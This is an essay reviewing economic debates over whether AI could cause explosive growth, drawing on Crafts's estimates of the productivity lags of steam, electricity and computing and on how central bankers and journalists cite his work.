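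The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs of this in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he reasoned that if machines could replace other inputs without limit, capital's share of income would rise towards 100% and productivity growth would speed up. The data failed most of his tests, and he concluded that runaway growth was not near. According to Jones and Tonetti, capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace it would reach 100% around 2170. Such tests can detect only changes that have already begun, so they cannot rule out a sudden one caused by AI systems that do not exist yet.

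Slow adoption could hold growth down even if machines could do everything. Benjamin Jones points out that replacing aircraft with something far better would mean scrapping airports as well as planes, and that pilots and doctors would fight to keep their jobs. Most people live in countries that do not fully use the technology already available. Davidson replied that AI could give expert advice in medicine, law or plumbing without any new infrastructure, and that a region that let AI automate its economy would soon outgrow those that did not. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but think this would generally require lasting cooperation between governments.

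Crafts and the J-curve economists give good reasons to expect delay, and the low use of AI in American factories in 2021 supports them. But delay is a weaker objection than permanent bottlenecks because it only postpones explosive growth. Jones and Davidson were closer by the end of their exchange than at the start. Jones allowed that a decade of 30% growth was more plausible than a century of it, which would make people 250 billion times richer, and Davidson agreed that such growth became less plausible the longer it had to last.

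### Which history is relevant?

Income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, computers and the internet all arrived during that time without permanently changing the rate. Over the past 10,000 years, however, growth has sped up. In the data Davidson used, growth of world output first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A simple curve fitted to these data reaches infinite output in 2047, which is a good reason not to take it literally. Davidson gives more weight to the recent record when forecasting the near future, and more to the long record when forecasting further ahead.

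Benjamin Jones does not think a past tenfold increase in growth rates makes another one likely. Estimates of ancient growth are so uncertain that the multiple could be ten, a hundred or more, whereas the increase in percentage points is fairly certain, at about three. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%. This is a good reply to anyone who rules out 30% growth because it has never happened, but it doesn't show that such growth is likely.

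The Industrial Revolution suggests a more specific reason why growth can jump. Before it, land limited the economy, because food, firewood and fodder for horses all needed land to grow. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimate that British wages grew more in the sixty years after 1800 than in the previous two hundred. Population and the capital stock also grew quickly, yet land rents hardly rose, which suggests that land had become less important. Coal is one likely reason, since a mine takes up far less land than a forest. If labour now limits the economy as land once did, AI that replaces labour could have a comparable effect.

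Crafts's work complicates this story. Steam engines cannot have freed Britain from its dependence on land by 1800, because even in 1830 they supplied no more power than water did. Coal burned for heat may have done so, and the food imports in Harley and Crafts's model would have helped. British growth stayed modest even after the country escaped this dependence, because the economy still depended on workers. Supporters of the explosive view would say this supports their case, because labour is the last major input that investment cannot produce. But Erdil and Besiroglu themselves list land and energy among the inputs that could become the next bottleneck.

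### Current forecasts

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. Jones and Tonetti cite two from 2024 at the low end. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. Both forecasts fall within the range of TFP contributions in Crafts's table.

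Jones and Tonetti's own simulations cover a much wider range of outcomes. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but weak links evidently do not rule out explosive growth, even in a model designed around them.

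Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the divide to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. The disagreement is also about timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Charles Jones's analysis but expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post gives 13% as the 2040 growth rate in Jones's fastest scenario, while the March draft gives 9.6% and warns that its numbers may change.

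## Who has cited Crafts on AI, and for what

Most people who cite Crafts on AI are central bankers, journalists and economists writing for a general readership. They want to know when AI will raise productivity and what it will do to workers. The forecasters who argue about 30% growth rely on other evidence, and none appears to have answered Crafts or used his estimates against an opponent.

Three of the uses described here come from the Bank of England. Crafts had given the Bank a presentation on AI as a general-purpose technology, according to Ricochet's *Is the age of fast economic growth really over*, which introduces an interview with him. Another early citation is in *Engines of Power* (2021), a paper on electricity, AI and military change that lists his growth accounting for the Industrial Revolution among its references.

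### From steam's slow start to grounds for optimism

The Economist's *The AI boom* (February 2023) cites Crafts for the finding that steam's contribution to British productivity growth peaked after 1850, nearly a century after Watt's patent. It explains such delays with the J-curve and the historian Robert Allen's argument that early industrial Britain was short of capital until factory owners had reinvested enough of their profits. The date is a fair summary of Crafts, although his later table shows a plateau from 1830 rather than a peak.

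The column omits Crafts's finding that each technology paid off sooner than the last, so a reader could easily conclude that he expected another very long wait. But it ends by allowing that AI might "break the historic mould" if it could handle almost any task a typical person can do, and notes that the sustained growth that came with steam was also unprecedented. It gives no estimate of how fast growth might become.

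In *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024), Ben-Ishai, Dean and four others, all at Google or its parent company Alphabet, list Crafts among researchers who think AI could be a general-purpose technology. He did think so, but they don't use his measurements in their argument. They conclude that the potential gains are immense but will not come automatically. In the forecasts they quote, AI would add between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points to annual American labour productivity growth. The top of that range is what computing added in its best years.

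Andrew Bailey (2025) drew a more hopeful lesson in *Growth*, a lecture he gave as Governor of the Bank of England. He cited Crafts for the finding that steam, electricity and computing each contributed more to income growth than the technology before it, and called this "grounds for optimism". Bailey said that by 2006 the cumulative gain from computing had matched what steam achieved over roughly a century. The American figures in Crafts's table put the date nearer 2001, so Bailey was not exaggerating. Like Crafts, he credited better education, better finance and government support for research.

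Bailey's footnotes list Crafts's 2018 book on British growth, not the article on AI. Three technologies also give little basis for extrapolation, and computing's contribution fell by more than half after 2004. But Bailey was hoping for a fairly modest gain and did not discuss explosive growth. British output per person had grown by 1.8% a year between 1990 and 2008 and by 0.7% a year in the following decade, so one extra percentage point would roughly restore the old rate.

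Niall Kishtainy (2025) comes closer than any other writer to using Crafts against forecasts of explosive growth, in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. He thinks history should make people wary of extreme predictions, and he cites Crafts on steam's slow and small effect. Kishtainy also calls the gains from computing unprecedented in their speed and size, expects AI to bring benefits sooner than earlier technologies did, and describes it as a new method of invention. Of the articles discussed here, his gives the most complete account of Crafts's position.

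Kishtainy adds that AI may not produce "the spectacular growth some enthusiasts project", but Crafts's evidence doesn't establish that. Kishtainy bases the claim instead on Nordhaus's tests and the physical side of the economy. He writes that AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers to take over completely. This weak-links argument is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot alone could cause explosive growth, but a weaker one if capable robots arrive too.

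### Jobs and the "not a template" remark

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (May 2026) cites Crafts in response to predictions of mass unemployment. It quotes his remark that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for technology that raises productivity but greatly reduces labour's share of national income. It concludes that mass unemployment from AI would be unprecedented.

That conclusion goes well beyond the remark, which is about labour's share, the part of national income that workers receive. That share can hold steady while many people lose their jobs, provided that others find work or earn more. In the abstract of his article, Crafts makes the same point about workers' living standards, which isn't a claim about unemployment either.

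The Economist's separate evidence on jobs is that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million to 12 million between 1760 and 1860, while unemployment generally stayed modest. The article also argues that new technology has always spread too slowly to put large numbers of people out of work for long. In 1830, all the steam engines in Britain had a combined power of about 1,000 modern cars.

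The historian Benjamin Schneider describes a case that contradicts this in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in the journal *Past & Present*. He estimates that around 1770, hand-spinning employed 8% of the British population, or about 700,000 people, nearly all of them women. Spinning machines destroyed that work within a few decades. The factories that replaced it employed less than 1% of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

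Britain kept no national unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. One of the most important is a survey by the Poor Law Commission of 1834, to which 1,563 parishes replied. Of these, 14% had no work for women, and another 34% had little or only irregular work for them. Schneider also looked at places that answered the survey and that the writer Arthur Young had described around 1770. More than 40% of these places had once had spinning, but none reported any by the 1830s. Half now had little or irregular work for women, compared with only one place in Young's time.

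These sources cannot show exactly how many women became unemployed. Schneider also calls the episode atypical, because spinning was such a large employer and its productivity rose more than a hundredfold. Even so, one case on this scale casts doubt on the claim that mass technological unemployment has never happened. It also weakens the argument from slow diffusion, because national productivity figures are a poor guide to how many people a new machine puts out of work. The early spinning machines ran on muscle and water, so hand-spinners were already losing their work when steam was contributing almost nothing to growth.

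Schneider's evidence is less of a problem for Crafts, whose claim was about incomes. But it raises a question about living standards, since a family that lost a spinner's earnings was worse off than one would think judging by the husband's wages alone.

The Economist's article suggests what to look for if AI turns out to be different, though it does not discuss explosive growth directly. According to the economist Robert Gordon, income per person in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than about 2.5% a year since 1300. Growth above that rate in the United States, together with weak wages and a jump in profits, would be an early sign of the disruption people fear.

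### The Bank of England in 2026

Bailey returned to the subject in May 2026 without naming Crafts. In *Can AI make Cutlery*, a Bank of England speech in Sheffield, he put the lag at eight decades for steam and four for electricity. Both figures are consistent with Crafts's, but other economic historians use similar dates, so Crafts may not have been the source.

Bailey was more cautious about timing than he had been the year before. He thought the cycle of invention might have shortened drastically, since newer AI models now replace old ones after three or four months. But he said it was an open question how soon this would raise productivity, because the largest gains tend to come from entirely new products and activities, which need further inventions. He again did not mention explosive growth.

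In August the Bank's staff blog published Sandra Batten's *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, which looks for early effects of AI in British data. It lists Crafts's 2021 article among the sources for a diagram of how AI can affect the economy. The diagram includes what Batten calls the efficiency channels, in which AI takes over tasks, helps people with them or creates new ones, and the innovation channels, in which it changes how research is done.

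Batten also takes up the idea of a method of invention and matches one to each industrial revolution: systematic experiment in the first, the industrial research laboratory in the second and the computer in the third. On this account, computing is the only earlier technology that was both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. That would make computing a closer precedent for AI than steam or electricity.

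During the American computer boom, productivity rose first in the industries that made the technology and later in those that used it. Batten looked for the same sequence in Britain by comparing 2023–2025 with 2010–2019. The contribution of computer programming and consultancy to annual growth in output per hour rose from 0.01 to 0.10 percentage points. Information services, which had previously reduced growth, added 0.06 points. The combined 0.16 points is close to the 0.13 that Crafts attributed to TFP growth among American computer makers in 1974–1990.

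These figures leave out telecommunications, where faster broadband raised measured productivity in the 2010s. With telecommunications included, the technology sector contributed more in the earlier period than in the recent one.

The evidence for industries that use AI is weaker. Industries where more companies had adopted AI tended to increase their contribution to growth, but adoption accounted for only about 10% of the variation between industries. If adoption and productivity were unrelated, chance would still produce a link at least this strong about 6.5% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff. Finance adopted AI heavily and still made a negative contribution. Batten presents the result only as a correlation. The post discusses present growth of a few tenths of a point and does not mention explosive growth.

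### What the growth forecasters use instead

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang do not mention Crafts in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, June 2023), though his work would have suited their argument. They observe that trend growth per person in the leading economies has never exceeded 3% a year, despite steam, electricity and computers. They cite the historian Robert Fogel, who found that railways added little to growth because canals and roads were almost as good. Most of their case rests on bottlenecks. They don't rule out explosive growth, and they think AI would be exciting enough if it turned out to be as important as the steam engine.

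The OECD's main paper on the subject does not cite Crafts either. But in *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2024) agree with him that AI may be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. They think AI differs from steam and electricity because it can act independently and improve itself, and they consider its long-run effect on productivity uncertain.

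Supporters of the explosive view often draw on a much longer history. Davidson relies on models of how population and ideas have grown together, including one by the economist Michael Kremer that starts a million years ago. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite Kremer. These models usually don't include individual technologies, so they don't address Crafts's question of how much steam or electricity added to growth over a few decades.

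Papers on AI also cite economists other than Crafts for scepticism about explosive growth and for the delay before measured gains appear. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its sceptical case from Nordhaus, who thought growth of 20% a year was at least a century away. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson for the delay.

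*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is closer to Crafts in outlook, since it compares AI to electricity and the internet. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades", which sounds slower than Crafts expected. Some of these authors may cite Crafts in passing, but no prominent argument for or against 30% growth seems to depend on his estimates.

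### Does a long lag mean a small gain?

Most writers who name Crafts represent him accurately but selectively. They mention the lag before gains arrive slightly more often than the finding that gains now arrive sooner, or the idea that AI could speed up invention. Only Kishtainy uses all three points. The others' selectiveness makes Crafts look more pessimistic about AI than he was.

Kishtainy also moves from steam's slow start to doubts about spectacular growth. But the eighty years it took for steam to matter is evidence about timing, and we can't infer from it how much AI could eventually add.

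A delay can reduce growth permanently if it recurs every time people invest. Erdil and Besiroglu examined this in an appendix, using a model in which savings take time to become working machines. Their result can be written as:

growth = (√(1 + 4 × *g* × *D*) − 1) ÷ (2 × *D*)

Here *g* is the growth rate without delay and *D* is the average delay in years. An economy that would otherwise grow by 30% a year grows by 19% with a three-year delay, 13% with a ten-year delay and 7.5% with a forty-year delay, which was roughly electricity's lag. Erdil and Besiroglu expect a delay of a few years and consider the effect small compared with the other uncertainties in their model. Such a delay would still take this economy below the threshold for explosive growth.

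Forty years is an extreme assumption, because the lags Crafts measured did not recur with each purchase. Manufacturers waited decades for steam to become cheap enough to use, but a mill owner who ordered an engine in 1870 had no such wait before it ran.
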